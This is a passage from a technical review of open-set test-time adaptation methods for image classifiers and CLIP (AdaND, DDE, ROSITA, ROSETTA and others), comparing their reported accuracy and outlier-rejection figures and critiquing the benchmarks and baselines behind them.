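Larger logits count as more evidence, so they lower U. The earlier logits (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) give the same softmax probabilities, but U is 0.46 for the first and 0.09 for the second. UAPA rescales U to run from 0 to 1 within each batch, which has the same drawback on clean streams as UniEnt's rescaling. It then takes a weighted average of U and the prototype distance. On Tiny-ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, U has a weight of only 0.1, so it can't change the combined score much.

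UAPA trains with UniEnt's entropy loss plus a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss pulls accepted images towards prototypes that are updated as the stream arrives, and lowers each rejected image's similarity to its closest prototype.

The method averaged 70.18% OSCR on the two CIFAR datasets, 2.08 points above UniEnt, the strongest baseline. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, it averaged 24.90% over two networks, 1.28 points above EATA. Replacing the new filter with UniEnt's mixture lowered the CIFAR average only to 69.42%, so most of the lead over UniEnt came from the rest of the method. Removing the contrastive loss lowered the CIFAR average to 68.63%.

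The baselines could have been stronger. Hu and colleagues ran UniEnt on Tent but left out UniEnt+, which had reached an average OSCR of 70.93% on EATA in its own paper, though with larger batches. UAPA on EATA reached 69.65%. UAPA also could not reliably reject outliers from the same dataset as the known classes. Its AUROC in that setting was 64.30%, the highest of the methods tested.

*DM-POSA* pairs each rejected image with a random accepted one and trains the model to make their predictions differ, rather than maximising entropy. If the method wrongly rejects a foggy car, the car's partner will usually belong to another class, so the training may help the model separate the two classes. On CIFAR-10-C, adding this loss raised accuracy from 83.72% to 86.49% and AUROC from 77.63% to 90.16%, an exception to the usual trade-off between them. Some of the gain may come from a learnable pattern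 that the method adds to the images at the same time. The loss also doesn't directly teach the model to be unsure about outliers, because confidently classifying a flamingo as a motorcycle gives a prediction that differs more from a typical truck prediction than an even split across the classes does.

### Following a wrongly rejected car

The foggy car from the feature-length example has a feature length of 5 and cosines of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 for car, truck and motorcycle, so its logits are 3, 2 and 1.5. Suppose the filter rejects it.

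Entropy maximisation lowers the car logit and raises the other two. ROSETTA's norm loss shortens the features. This example shortens them by 20% and assumes, for simplicity, that their direction stays the same. The step sizes are arbitrary, so the kinds of change can be compared but their sizes can't. The last column is negative energy, which should be higher for known classes.

| Stage | Car | Truck | Motorcycle | Negative energy |
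|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 3.46 |
| Entropy maximisation, step size 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 3.36 |
| ROSETTA, features 20% shorter | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 2.96 |

Car keeps the highest logit in both cases, but the effect on other images can differ. Suppose another foggy car has logits of 2.1 for car and 2.0 for truck, and the shared parameters move its logits in the same way. Entropy maximisation changes them to about 1.82 and 2.13, so the model now classifies it as a truck. Shortening its features by 20% gives 1.68 and 1.60, so it is still classified as a car. In practice the norm loss subtracts equal amounts from large and small features, so it can also change the feature vector's direction somewhat.

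ROSETTA lowers the negative energy of the first car by 0.50, compared with 0.10 under entropy maximisation, so a system that rejects inputs by energy becomes more likely to reject foggy cars. This problem would not show up in accuracy alone, because the predicted labels may still be right, but each rejection would count as an error in AccS.

ROSITA's treatment of the wrongly rejected car depends on how low the car scores. Suppose the threshold on CLIP's similarity is 0.24 and the rejected group has a mean of 0.20. If the car scores 0.22, ROSITA rejects it but doesn't train on it, so the model is unharmed. If thicker fog lowers the score to 0.18, ROSITA treats the car as a reliable outlier and moves its features towards stored outliers and away from the nearest known-class features, which are probably those of other cars. ROSITA also adds the foggy car to the outlier bank and can then use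 it as a negative for correctly accepted cars, which pushes their features away from it.

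## Does a separate noise detector work better than adapting the classifier?

The methods that train on the stream mostly change the same network that classifies the trucks, so a mistaken pseudo-label can affect both which inputs the model rejects and how it labels the rest. After finding that filtered Tent often performed worse than frozen CLIP, Cao and colleagues proposed separating rejection from classification. They leave CLIP frozen and train a small separate component, AdaND (adaptive noise detector), which only decides whether to accept an image.

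If AdaND's noise detector learns from a wrong label, it may reject more foggy trucks. But the trucks it accepts get the same labels as before, and mistakes can't build up in the classifier. The detector has only about 1,000 parameters, so an operator who suspects a problem can delete it and start again.

### How AdaND learns from the stream

AdaND handles images one at a time:

1. CLIP's frozen image encoder turns the image into a feature vector.
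2. The MCM score and the variance rule give the image a pseudo-label, "accept" or "reject".
3. The features and pseudo-label enter a queue. After every eighth image, AdaND also generates an image of Gaussian noise, encodes it and adds it to the queue with the label "reject".
4. When the queue holds 128 entries, AdaND takes one training step on them and empties it.
5. CLIP's own decision stands until AdaND has made ten updates. After that, the detector decides, and CLIP classifies whatever it accepts.

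The detector is a single linear layer with two outputs, which softmax turns into probabilities for "accept" and "reject". The loss is cross-entropy. An image's score is its "accept" probability. The variance rule sets the threshold from the latest 512 scores, including those of the noise images.

Noise makes up a ninth of the queue, so ten updates take about 1,140 real images. The wait matters little. On CIFAR-10, AccH was 92.37% with no wait, 93.34% with ten updates and 91.72% with fifty. (The paper's pseudo-code differs from its text. It switches to the detector after ten images instead of ten updates, and scores an image by the larger of the two probabilities, which would give a confident rejection a high score.)

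On ImageNet, with equal numbers of known-class images and outliers, AdaND's AccH averaged 73.09% over four outlier datasets, against 64.77% for frozen CLIP and 57.66% for filtered Tent. AdaND also had a higher AccS than frozen CLIP (62.24% against 53.38%) and a higher AccN (88.67% against 82.38%). AdaND and frozen CLIP classify accepted images the same way, so the gain in AccS comes entirely from wrongly rejecting fewer known-class images.

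AdaND was slightly slower than frozen CLIP, taking 0.127 seconds per image compared with 0.113, and used almost the same amount of memory. In batches of 128, Tent took about twice as long per image as AdaND and used three times the memory.

### Why inject noise?

The variance rule always splits the scores into two groups and rejects the lower one, so on a clean stream it rejects known-class images. Noise images can form the lower group instead, but only if their scores are low enough.

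Suppose known-class scores follow a bell curve, all noise images get the same score, and there is one noise image for every eight inputs. The unweighted variance formula then gives these results on a clean stream.

| Noise images' score | Known-class images rejected |
|---|---|
| No noise images | 50% |
| 1 standard deviation below the known-class mean | 44% |
| 2 standard deviations below | 14% |
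| 3 standard deviations below | 1% |

CLIP probably doesn't score noise images low enough. Training a detector on them can correct this, because their labels are certain to be right. The ImageNet ablation is consistent with this explanation.

| Version | Clean stream: AccS | Noisy stream: AccS | AccN | AccH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 47.68 | 53.38 | 82.38 | 64.77 |
| Frozen CLIP with noise | 50.07 | 53.95 | 81.65 | 64.95 |
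| Detector without noise | 37.54 | 60.64 | 91.73 | 73.00 |
| Detector with noise | 63.96 | 62.24 | 88.67 | 73.09 |

Without added noise, the detector does worse on the clean stream than frozen CLIP, presumably because it learns CLIP's arbitrary split between easy and hard photographs. If CLIP's accuracy without rejections is the 66.62% that Zhu and colleagues report, the detector without added noise wrongly rejected about 44% of the images CLIP would have classified correctly, and the detector with added noise only about 4%.

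The type of noise hardly matters. Cao and colleagues chose Gaussian noise because it belongs to no known class and takes no effort to collect, but uniform, salt-and-pepper and Poisson noise all gave an AccH between 73.03% and 73.13% on ImageNet.

The amount of injected noise matters more. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the detector rejected 90.42% of outliers without injected noise, 81.99% with one noise image for every eight inputs, 74.64% with one for every four, and 67.83% with one for every two. A likely reason is that noise looks so unlike a photograph that the widest gap in the scores falls between noise and photographs of any kind. The detector then accepts outliers that resemble the known classes. On NINCO, a set of such outliers for ImageNet, the noise that protects the detector on clean streams cut its rejection rate from 77.99% to 55.70%, below frozen CLIP's 71.90%.

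### How can the detector beat its own labels?

AdaND makes fewer mistakes than frozen CLIP, even though all of its training labels for real images come from frozen CLIP. This is possible when CLIP's mistakes are scattered.

Take a group of images that the linear layer can't tell apart, and suppose that CLIP accepts a share q of them. If the detector gives the whole group the probability p of "accept", its average loss is

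−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q. If CLIP accepts 15% of the flamingos by mistake, a well-trained detector gives every flamingo a score near 0.15, including those that CLIP accepted. A threshold between 0.15 and the trucks' scores then rejects all the flamingos. In effect, the detector takes a majority vote among similar images. The MCM score can't do this, because it depends only on how well each image matches the class names.

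More generally, suppose CLIP accepts a share a of known-class samples and b of outliers, and its mistakes don't depend on what the images look like. The chance that an image gets the label "accept" is then

b + (a − b) · P(known class | features)

If a is greater than b, a detector that learned this perfectly would rank images in the same order as one trained on true labels, but its best threshold might not be 0.5.

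But CLIP's mistakes do depend on what the images look like. If CLIP rejects 70% of the trucks in thick fog, the detector learns a score of about 0.30 for all of them and may reject the 30% that CLIP got right. Majority voting removes scattered errors but makes systematic ones worse. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that AdaND may fail where CLIP's detection is poor.

They also tried replacing CLIP's pseudo-labels with the detector's own, which seems sensible once the detector is more accurate than CLIP. On CIFAR-10, this raised AccH from 93.34% to 94.00%, but on ImageNet, AccH fell from 73.09% to 41.34%. AccS on ImageNet rose to 65.57%, while AccN dropped from 88.67% to 48.47%. The average AccH is much lower than the harmonic mean of the average AccS and AccN, which suggests that the detector collapsed on some of the four outlier datasets and still worked on others. Cao and colleagues attribute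 the failure to accumulating errors. Keeping the detector separate protects the classifier from the feedback loop, but the detector also needs a source of labels that its own training can't change.

### What does a frozen classifier give up?

AdaND never learns to recognise trucks better in fog. Its AccS can't exceed the accuracy of frozen CLIP, however many foggy frames arrive.

Combining AdaND with Tent removes this limit. On CIFAR-10, using AdaND to choose Tent's training samples raised AccS from 89.32% to 93.61% but lowered AccN from 97.79% to 94.30%, so AccH barely improved. AccN probably fell because the detector and classifier share an image encoder. When Tent changes the encoder's normalisation layers, it also changes the features the detector uses.

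Zhu and colleagues make the related criticism that AdaND classifies an image by comparing it with the class texts and ignores how the images of each class in the stream are distributed. They also object that it needs many samples before it works well and that online training slows it down.

The first two objections follow from the design, but their evidence on speed is inconsistent. They report that AdaND took 6.59 minutes to run the test and processed 285 images per second. The figures for the other methods imply a test of about 60,000 images, which would take only 3.5 minutes at that rate. Their own method took 1.84 minutes, so it was faster than AdaND by either figure.

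### Estimating distributions instead of training

Zhu and colleagues propose an alternative called dual distribution estimation (DDE). It changes the classifier's predictions by combining them with statistics from the stream, but it takes no gradient steps and leaves both of CLIP's encoders frozen.

DDE starts with negative labels, an idea from *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). With a fixed set of these extra words, FPR95 on ImageNet was 25.40%, compared with 42.74% for MCM.

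DDE starts with 10,000 negative labels and scores each image by the known classes' share of the softmax. It stores images that score at least 0.75 in one cache and those that score below 0.25 in another, with up to 1,000 images in each. It does not store images with scores in between.

DDE uses the caches to choose which negative labels to keep. For each word, it computes the word's average share of the softmax on the low-scoring images and subtracts its average share on the high-scoring ones. For a vehicle classifier, "leaf" might get 0.20 on the first group and 0.01 on the second, so it is worth keeping. "Motorway" matches the background of truck pictures, so it might get 0.02 and 0.15 and should be dropped. On ImageNet, DDE keeps the 500 words with the largest differences.

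Dropping words also helps because many poor matches can together lower an image's score. Suppose an image of a truck in fog has a similarity of 0.25 to "truck" and 0.16 to every negative label, and the other classes contribute almost nothing. At a temperature of 0.01, its score is 0.45 with 10,000 negative labels and 0.94 with 500.

To classify the accepted images, DDE fits two Gaussian distributions to each class. The inclusion Gaussian describes confidently accepted images for which CLIP ranks that class first. The exclusion Gaussian describes those for which it ranks the class second, such as cars that could pass for trucks. Each Gaussian gives a logit

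fₖ(x) = μₖᵀΣₖ⁻¹x − ½ μₖᵀΣₖ⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ

where x is the image's feature vector, μₖ is the mean, Σₖ is the covariance matrix and πₖ is the prior probability of the class, which is the same for all classes. DDE then adds the difference between the two to CLIP's usual logit:

cos(x, tₖ)/τ + α(fₖ,inclusion − 0.5 fₖ,exclusion)

Here tₖ is the class text, and α rises from 0 to 1 as images arrive.

The formula for fₖ is exact only if all classes share one covariance matrix. DDE estimates a separate matrix for each class, so the terms that the formula leaves out differ between classes. The estimates must also be rough, because ImageNet has 50 test images per class, while CLIP's features here have 512 dimensions. At the default setting, α reaches 1 after 200 images, when at most a fifth of the 1,000 classes can have appeared. DDE still works well, and raising α ten times more slowly lowered AccH only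 from 78.00% to 77.68%.

On ImageNet, DDE's AccH averaged 76.79%, compared with 73.09% for AdaND. DDE improved on both parts of that score, with an AccS of 65.55% and an AccN of 92.94%. Its FPR95 was 9.80%, compared with 16.00% for AdaND. The ablation below appears to use scene photographs from SUN as the outliers.

| Version | AccS | AccN | AccH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 53.43 | 83.96 | 65.30 |
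| Inclusion Gaussians | 61.87 | 88.34 | 72.77 |
| Both Gaussians | 62.69 | 88.90 | 73.52 |
| Selected negative labels | 55.72 | 95.99 | 70.51 |
| Both Gaussians and selected labels | 64.14 | 95.76 | 76.82 |
| With the adaptive threshold | 65.57 | 96.25 | 78.00 |

AdaND reached 72.77% on the same outliers, so the Gaussians alone do about as well as a trained detector. Most of the improvement in outlier rejection comes from the selected negative labels, and the exclusion Gaussians add less than a point of AccH.

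The two Gaussians also raise accuracy on a clean stream from 66.62% to 70.34%, which AdaND can't do. Using them is a form of classifier adaptation, and wrong pseudo-labels can affect it. An outlier that scores above 0.75 becomes part of some class's description. But DDE only updates averages, so one such image has limited influence on a class with many other images, and no gradient step can spread the error through the encoder.

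The comparison with AdaND isn't quite even, since DDE can use a large vocabulary and AdaND can't. AdaNeg, an earlier method that uses negative labels and trains nothing, had an AccH of 73.06% in the same comparison, almost the same as AdaND's, so training a detector isn't the only way to reach this accuracy.

### Detectors that learn what outliers look like

Other methods also learn from outliers in the stream, but their aim is to detect outliers, with little or no attention to improving classification.

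*AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) trains the classifier itself as the detector instead of adding a separate one. When an image's softmax confidence is far below the average for training images, AUTO updates the network's last block of layers to spread its prediction more evenly across classes. On CIFAR-100, this update alone cut accuracy on known classes from 77.51% to 65.92%.

Also training on a memory with one image per class, initially filled from the training data, restored accuracy to 77.55% and lowered FPR95 from 60.26% to 12.54%. Adding a loss that discourages the model from changing its original labels raised accuracy to 77.90%.

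On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, AUTO reduced FPR95 from 64.74% to 13.47%, but accuracy fell from 76.12% to 73.38%. With a vision transformer, accuracy rose from 78.01% to 79.45%. Adapting the classifier can therefore produce a good detector without a large loss of accuracy, at least when some labelled training images are available to initialize the memory.

Later methods mostly do not change the classifier. *OODD* (2025) describes a priority queue that stores the features of likely outliers. A new image gets a lower score if its features resemble the stored ones. For example, after a few frames with a leaf on the lens, the next such frame should be easier to reject. Scores can be very unstable at the start, when the queue is empty.

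AdaNeg also stores image features, but uses negative labels to decide which ones to keep. In *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed negative labels cover the space outside the known classes too thinly and don't adapt as the images change. Their method updates both the negative labels and the stored image features as the stream runs.

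Ye, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *TTL*, do without a vocabulary. Their method, test-time textual learning, gives each known class an additional "outlier" text. Both texts start as "a photo of a truck", but the words before "truck" in the outlier text become adjustable vectors. The outlier probability is the outlier texts' share of the softmax:

p(x) = Σ(outlier texts) exp(sₖ/τ) / [Σ(class texts) exp(sₖ/τ) + Σ(outlier texts) exp(sₖ/τ)]

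It starts at 0.5 for every image because the two sets of texts are identical. Training then raises it for images that MCM and the variance rule reject and lowers it for images they accept.

Ye and colleagues warn that wrongly rejected known-class images pull the outlier texts towards the known classes, and that this influence grows with each batch. They therefore apply the variance rule again to the rejected images' outlier probabilities. A second loss raises the outlier probability for the upper group and lowers it for the doubtful lower group. This should help a foggy truck that the first rule only just rejected. But if thick fog gives the truck a high outlier probability, the second loss makes the mistake worse.

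The method also keeps a bank of up to 2,048 learned outlier texts, favouring those least like the known classes, and lowers the score of any image that matches one. On ImageNet, training the texts reduced FPR95 from 42.77% to 30.56%, adding the bank reduced it to 18.40%, and adding the second loss reduced it to 12.46%. Stopping the updates after 1,280 images gave 14.21%, so most of the benefit came early.

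Zhu and colleagues and Ye and colleagues compared several of these detectors on ImageNet with the same four outlier datasets.

| Method | FPR95 in Zhu and colleagues | FPR95 in Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 42.74 | 42.77 |
| Fixed negative labels | 25.40 | 26.10 |
| OODD | 19.90 | 23.64 |
| AdaNeg | 18.92 | 19.22 |
| AdaND | 16.00 | 24.50 |
| Test-time textual learning | – | 12.46 |
| DDE | 9.80 | – |

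The two papers report similar figures for MCM, fixed negative labels and AdaNeg, but AdaND is 8.5 points worse in Ye and colleagues' comparison, where it falls behind AdaNeg. Neither paper explains the difference. AdaND's result may depend on the order or mix of the stream it trains on, so its lead over AdaNeg is uncertain. DDE's lead over test-time textual learning is also uncertain, because neither comparison includes both methods.

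These figures also don't measure how many known-class images a complete system would classify correctly. When Zhu and colleagues paired OODD with a classifier, the combination had an AccH of 70.65%, below AdaNeg's but well above frozen CLIP's.

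## Do the fixes hold up when the stream changes?

Most of the gains so far were measured by researchers testing their own methods on networks, classes and outliers they chose themselves. Later researchers often rerun older methods as baselines. These reruns are a harder test, but they aren't neutral, because the researchers usually have their own method to promote.

### A different network or set of classes

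SoTTA beat the frozen model by more than 20 points on its own noisy CIFAR-10-C streams. When Cao and colleagues ran it on CLIP with ImageNet as the known classes, its AccH was 59.47%, against 64.77% for frozen CLIP. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, it scored slightly higher than frozen CLIP, at 72.99% against 71.81%.

On ImageNet, SoTTA does worse than frozen CLIP only at rejecting outliers. Its AccS was 53.39%, almost the same as frozen CLIP's 53.38%, but its AccN was 67.16%, compared with 82.38% for frozen CLIP. This drop couldn't have shown up in SoTTA's original tests, which measured only accuracy on known classes. Training on outliers explains most of the shortfall, but SoTTA still reached only 63.40% when it trained only on true known-class samples.

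Some of SoTTA's wins are also too small to trust. On CIFAR-10, it led frozen CLIP by 0.41 points in the main run, but by an average of 0.15 points over five random orders of the same images. SoTTA's result had a standard deviation of 0.44 points across those orders.

Changing the network hurt performance more. With CLIP's ResNet-50 in place of its vision transformer, SoTTA scored 36.23% on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.16% for frozen CLIP. AccS also fell this time, from 49.87% to 24.26%. With a larger transformer, SoTTA scored 86.74% and frozen CLIP 90.02%. AdaND, which trains only a small detector, beat frozen CLIP by 14 points with ResNet-50 and by 6 with the larger transformer.

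UniEnt hardly changed anything when Sreenivas and Biswas moved it to CLIP. On ImageNet-C with handwritten digits as the outliers, its AccH was 41.53%, against 41.43% for frozen CLIP. On CIFAR-10-C the figures were 75.62% and 75.57%. The single-image stream may be more to blame than CLIP. UniEnt's loss includes a term that keeps the average prediction of a batch spread over the classes. If the batch is one accepted image with prediction p, the average prediction is p itself, and the loss becomes

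L = H(p) − λ₂H(p) = (1 − λ₂)H(p)

If Sreenivas and Biswas kept the loss unchanged, the term meant to balance the classes would only have weakened the update, halving it at λ₂ = 0.5 and cancelling it at λ₂ = 1.

The ranking of methods that don't update CLIP's weights also depends on the classes. In Zhu and colleagues' tables, AdaND and AdaNeg almost tie on ImageNet, but on bird species AdaND scores 66.14% and AdaNeg 71.93%. Across nine known-class datasets, AdaND scores higher than AdaNeg on five and lower on four. DMN, which improves the classifier with stored image features and wasn't designed for outliers, beats AdaND on birds, cars and pets. On cars and pets, DMN rejects slightly fewer outliers than AdaND but classifies the known classes better. AdaND can't learn to classify them better because its classifier is frozen.

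DDE leads on all nine of those datasets. Zhu and colleagues also report that DDE has the best average on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but that comparison leaves out AdaND. Cao and colleagues report higher figures for AdaND on both, with 93.34% against DDE's 91.58% on CIFAR-10 and 70.19% against 69.52% on CIFAR-100.

### More or fewer outliers

Cao and colleagues varied the share of outliers on 11 known-class datasets. AdaND beat frozen CLIP on every dataset at every share, including on clean streams. As outliers became more common, SoTTA's AccH fell steadily on six of the datasets, including the two in the table, but rose on two others, including the bird dataset.

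| Known classes | Method | 25% outliers | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Frozen CLIP | 86.39 | 86.47 | 86.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | SoTTA | 89.26 | 86.88 | 73.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | AdaND | 92.43 | 93.34 | 92.21 |
| ImageNet | Frozen CLIP | 63.66 | 64.77 | 65.50 |
| ImageNet | SoTTA | 61.63 | 59.47 | 54.68 |
| ImageNet | AdaND | 72.62 | 73.09 | 71.52 |

AdaND can fall behind other methods when outliers are less common. On CIFAR-100 with 25% outliers, it scored 65.29%, below SoTTA (67.57%) and filtered Tent (67.19%). It rejected 75.14% of the outliers, while frozen CLIP rejected 85.17%. The noise images that AdaND injects may be part of the reason. With 25% outliers, it trains on one noise image for every two real outliers, compared with one for every four when outliers make up half the stream, so the detector learns more about noise and less about the outliers it will meet.

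Sreenivas and Biswas also varied the ratio of known-class samples to outliers from 0.2 to 0.8, using CIFAR-10-C and handwritten digits. ROSITA's AccH stayed between 82.96% and 84.51%, while the outlier-prototype method of Li and colleagues ranged from 62.31% to 82.90%. If Sreenivas and Biswas's definition of the ratio is taken literally, outliers made up between 56% and 83% of every stream, so we can learn little from this test about ordinary use.

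DDE looks even steadier, losing only about a point of AccH as the noise rate rose from 0.1 to 0.7. But it isn't clear what Zhu and colleagues varied. They describe it as the noise ratio of the "positive and negative images", the same phrase they use for the contents of DDE's two caches. The test may therefore have put wrong images into the caches instead of adding more outliers to the stream.

None of these tests used a share between zero and 10%, where a road camera would probably spend most of its time.

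### Outliers that resemble the known classes

CLIP-based methods have little trouble with random noise, but outliers that look like the known classes are much harder and overturn several of the rankings. Zhu and colleagues mixed ImageNet with SSB-Hard and NINCO, two image sets that resemble ImageNet's classes but belong to none of them.

| Method | SSB-Hard: AccS | AccN | AccH | NINCO: AccH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
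| Frozen CLIP | 49.59 | 58.10 | 53.51 | 60.15 |
| TPT | 48.99 | 60.61 | 54.18 | 62.46 |
| AdaNeg | 52.54 | 63.34 | 57.44 | 56.30 |
| OODD | 58.88 | 34.57 | 43.56 | 53.42 |
| AdaND | 62.47 | 27.17 | 37.87 | 58.60 |
| DDE | 61.48 | 61.59 | 61.53 | 65.27 |

AdaND accepted almost three quarters of the SSB-Hard outliers, although it had rejected 88.67% of the outliers in the usual ImageNet tests. A faulty rerun probably doesn't explain this, because Zhu and colleagues measured an AccN of 57.43% for AdaND on NINCO, close to the 55.70% that Cao and colleagues got in their own tests. Among the methods designed for outliers, only DDE beat frozen CLIP on both collections.

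AdaND also scored below frozen CLIP on CIFAR-100 when the outliers were scenes from the Places dataset, at 52.13% against 53.27%. The order of the images may explain the lower score, since over five random orders AdaND averaged 54.82% and frozen CLIP 53.25%. The test is also questionable because CIFAR-100's classes include forest, mountain and sea, so some of the Places "outliers" may have belonged to a CIFAR-100 class.

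ROSITA's results suggest that adaptation sometimes teaches a model to tell two datasets apart more than to tell known objects from unknown ones. With snow-corrupted CIFAR-10 images as the known classes, ROSITA gained 5.4 points over frozen CLIP when the outliers came from Tiny-ImageNet, but only 0.7 when they came from CIFAR-100-C. Both outlier sets show everyday objects, but only the CIFAR-100-C images have the same kind of corruption as the known classes. With those outliers, ROSITA (69.56%) also scored below TDA (70.13%), which stores image features and does no training.

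*Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* shows a similar narrowing for ordinary classifiers. ROSETTA on Tent led UniEnt by 1.5 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10-C, where the outliers were house numbers. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, where the outliers were ImageNet-O pictures with the same corruptions, the two methods scored 64.01% and 63.92%. Both still improved on the frozen model, which scored 53.79%.

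Zhu and colleagues also tested medical and industrial images. On the medical test, AccH was 33.45% for frozen CLIP, 36.82% for AdaND and 45.96% for DDE. On the industrial test, the same methods scored 60.63%, 64.25% and 71.15%. The results are hard to use because Zhu and colleagues don't name the datasets or say whether these images were the known classes or the outliers. If the known classes were still ImageNet's and frozen CLIP classified them about as well as usual, its medical score would mean that it rejected only about a quarter of the medical images. It seems more likely that the medical images were the known classes and that CLIP was poor at recognising them.

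### Faster changes and longer runs

A method that learns from the stream may not have enough time to learn before the conditions change. Sreenivas and Biswas ran ROSITA through all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C in sequence, with handwritten digits as the outliers, and varied how many images each corruption lasted. The last row comes from their separate test of continuously changing conditions, which appears to use all 10,000 images per corruption.

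| Images per corruption | Frozen CLIP | ROSITA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.41 | 61.64 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 61.42 | 67.97 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 63.30 | 73.24 | 9.9 |
| Full set | 64.04 | 65.26 | 1.2 |

With 100 images per corruption, ROSITA gained almost nothing. That stream was also short overall, so we can't tell from this test whether the speed of change or the lack of data was the problem.

The drop in the last row is more worrying. If the two tests differed only in length, the longer run removed most of ROSITA's advantage, as expected if errors accumulate. TDA, which can't accumulate errors in its weights, beat ROSITA on the full set with 66.44%. ROSITA kept a larger lead when ImageNet-C corruptions changed gradually, with 34.84% against 31.01% for frozen CLIP and 33.87% for TDA.

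When Cao and colleagues updated filtered Tent after every image, its results became more extreme on CIFAR-100, as they had on CIFAR-10. On a clean stream, its AccS was 63.66%, far above frozen CLIP's 44.69%. When half the images were outliers, its AccH was only 19.82%, compared with 60.61% for frozen CLIP. It lost both accuracy on the known classes and the ability to reject outliers.

AdaND is safer on short streams. A stream of fewer than about 1,100 images ends before the detector takes over, so the results are the frozen model's, and adaptation neither harms nor improves them. DDE starts to use its estimates sooner. Zhu and colleagues split a run into successive segments and found that its AccH stayed stable across them.

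### Video and road scenes

The tests of ROSETTA on video also include UniEnt, whose results vary widely with the direction of the shift. The known classes are seven actions, such as walking and jumping, performed by humans, animals or cartoon characters, and the outliers are kitchen videos. When a model trained on cartoons was tested on animals, UniEnt had the best AUROC of any method, 79.28%, compared with 77.74% for AEO with ROSETTA's losses. When a model trained on humans was tested on cartoons, UniEnt's AUROC was 31.86%, much worse than guessing but better than the frozen model's 22.49%.

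Adaptation didn't always help with classification either. On the shift from cartoons to animals, the frozen model had the highest accuracy, at 67.88%. The comparison covers only four of the six possible shifts between the three types of performer.

Of these tests, the one on road scenes is closest to the vehicle camera example. The model labels every pixel, and the images show real fog, night, rain and snow instead of artificial corruptions. The model made one pass through 400 unlabelled images of each condition. ROSETTA raised Tent's overlap score by 0.24 points in rain and by 0.01 at night (from 40.70% to 40.71%). UniEnt lowered the score slightly in three of the four conditions and left it unchanged in the fourth.

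These differences are too small to matter much, and the comparison has no frozen model, so it can't show whether adapting was worthwhile. The outliers are pixels without a class label, but the only reported measure is the overlap score for known classes. A system could score well and still label a flamingo as road. The images come from a prepared dataset, so the test doesn't reproduce the repetition, long gaps and sudden bursts of a recorded deployment stream.

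### Where each method lost to the frozen model

For each method, the table shows a case where it clearly does worse than the frozen model, if there is one. The figures come from Cao and colleagues, Sreenivas and Biswas, Zhu and colleagues, and the ROSETTA paper. Each pair lists the method's score first and the frozen model's second, in AccH unless marked otherwise.

| Method | What it updates | Where tested | Where it lost to the frozen model |
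|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, filtered | Normalisation scales and shifts | CLIP, 11 known-class datasets | ImageNet: 57.66 / 64.77 |
| SoTTA | Normalisation layers | CLIP, the same 11 datasets | CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50: 36.23 / 64.16 |
| Outlier prototypes (Li and colleagues) | CLIP's normalisation layers, prototype pool | CLIP, single images | CIFAR-100-C with Tiny-ImageNet: 31.83 / 45.80 |
| UniEnt | Normalisation layers | Ordinary classifiers, CLIP, video, road scenes | VisDA with digits: 78.09 / 78.28 |
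| ROSITA | CLIP's normalisation layers, feature banks | CLIP and MaPLe, single images | No loss in AccH; FPR95 with MaPLe on CIFAR-10-C and house numbers: 13.15 / 7.86 |
| ROSETTA | Normalisation layers, class prototypes | Ordinary classifiers, video, road scenes | FPR95 on ImageNet-C: 95.08 / 94.74 |
| AdaND | Separate linear detector | CLIP, 11 datasets and near outliers | ImageNet with SSB-Hard: 37.87 / 53.51 |
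| AdaNeg | Stored image features | CLIP, nine datasets and near outliers | ImageNet with NINCO: 56.30 / 60.15 |
| DDE | Class averages, choice of negative labels | CLIP, 11 datasets and near outliers | None, but all results come from its own paper |

The losses for UniEnt and ROSETTA are small enough to be chance, but SoTTA and AdaND each have a condition in which unadapted CLIP would have done much better. DDE shows no loss, which is encouraging, especially on near outliers, but its results may be optimistic, as methods' early results usually are, because it hasn't been independently tested.

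### How much can the benchmarks tell?

Nearly all of these streams take their outliers from a different dataset, so a detector can succeed by recognising which dataset an image comes from. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so they look blurred when enlarged for CLIP, while the scene and texture photographs mixed in with them are sharper. AdaND's linear layer could learn that difference without learning anything about unknown objects. This would be consistent with its near-perfect rejection of house numbers and its failure on SSB-Hard, but neither result proves it.

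Baselines are another weak point. Cao and colleagues set SoTTA's confidence threshold to 0.5 for every dataset, whereas its designers had chosen a different value for each dataset they used. A single threshold is fairer when the stream is unknown, but it doesn't show SoTTA's best performance.

Zhu and colleagues appear to have copied their figures for frozen CLIP, Tent, TPT and AdaND from Cao and colleagues, since the averages match to the second decimal. But they may have tested DDE on a stream with fewer outliers. Cao and colleagues mixed known classes and outliers equally. Zhu and colleagues' running times imply about 60,000 images, which would fit ImageNet's 50,000 validation images plus 10,000 outliers, so outliers may have made up only a sixth of DDE's stream. This difference probably doesn't explain DDE's lead of almost four points over AdaND, because frozen CLIP's AccH changes by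 only about a point between 25% and 50% outliers. The wording of the class prompts may explain some of the lead, since DDE scored 78.00% with its best prompt and 76.80% with a plainer one.

A few results also depend on figures that look misplaced. In Zhu and colleagues' test on outliers far from ImageNet's classes, DDE's FPR95 for textures is 14.42%, but their main results give 20.85% for textures and 14.42% for Places. With 20.85%, DDE's average would be 17.72% instead of 15.58%, slightly worse than AdaNeg's 17.31% and AdaND's 17.51%. Cao and colleagues give two accuracies for filtered Tent on clean CIFAR-100 streams: 41.90%, which is below frozen CLIP, and 53.54%, which is well above it. The lower figure is probably the mistake, since it is identical to TPT's.

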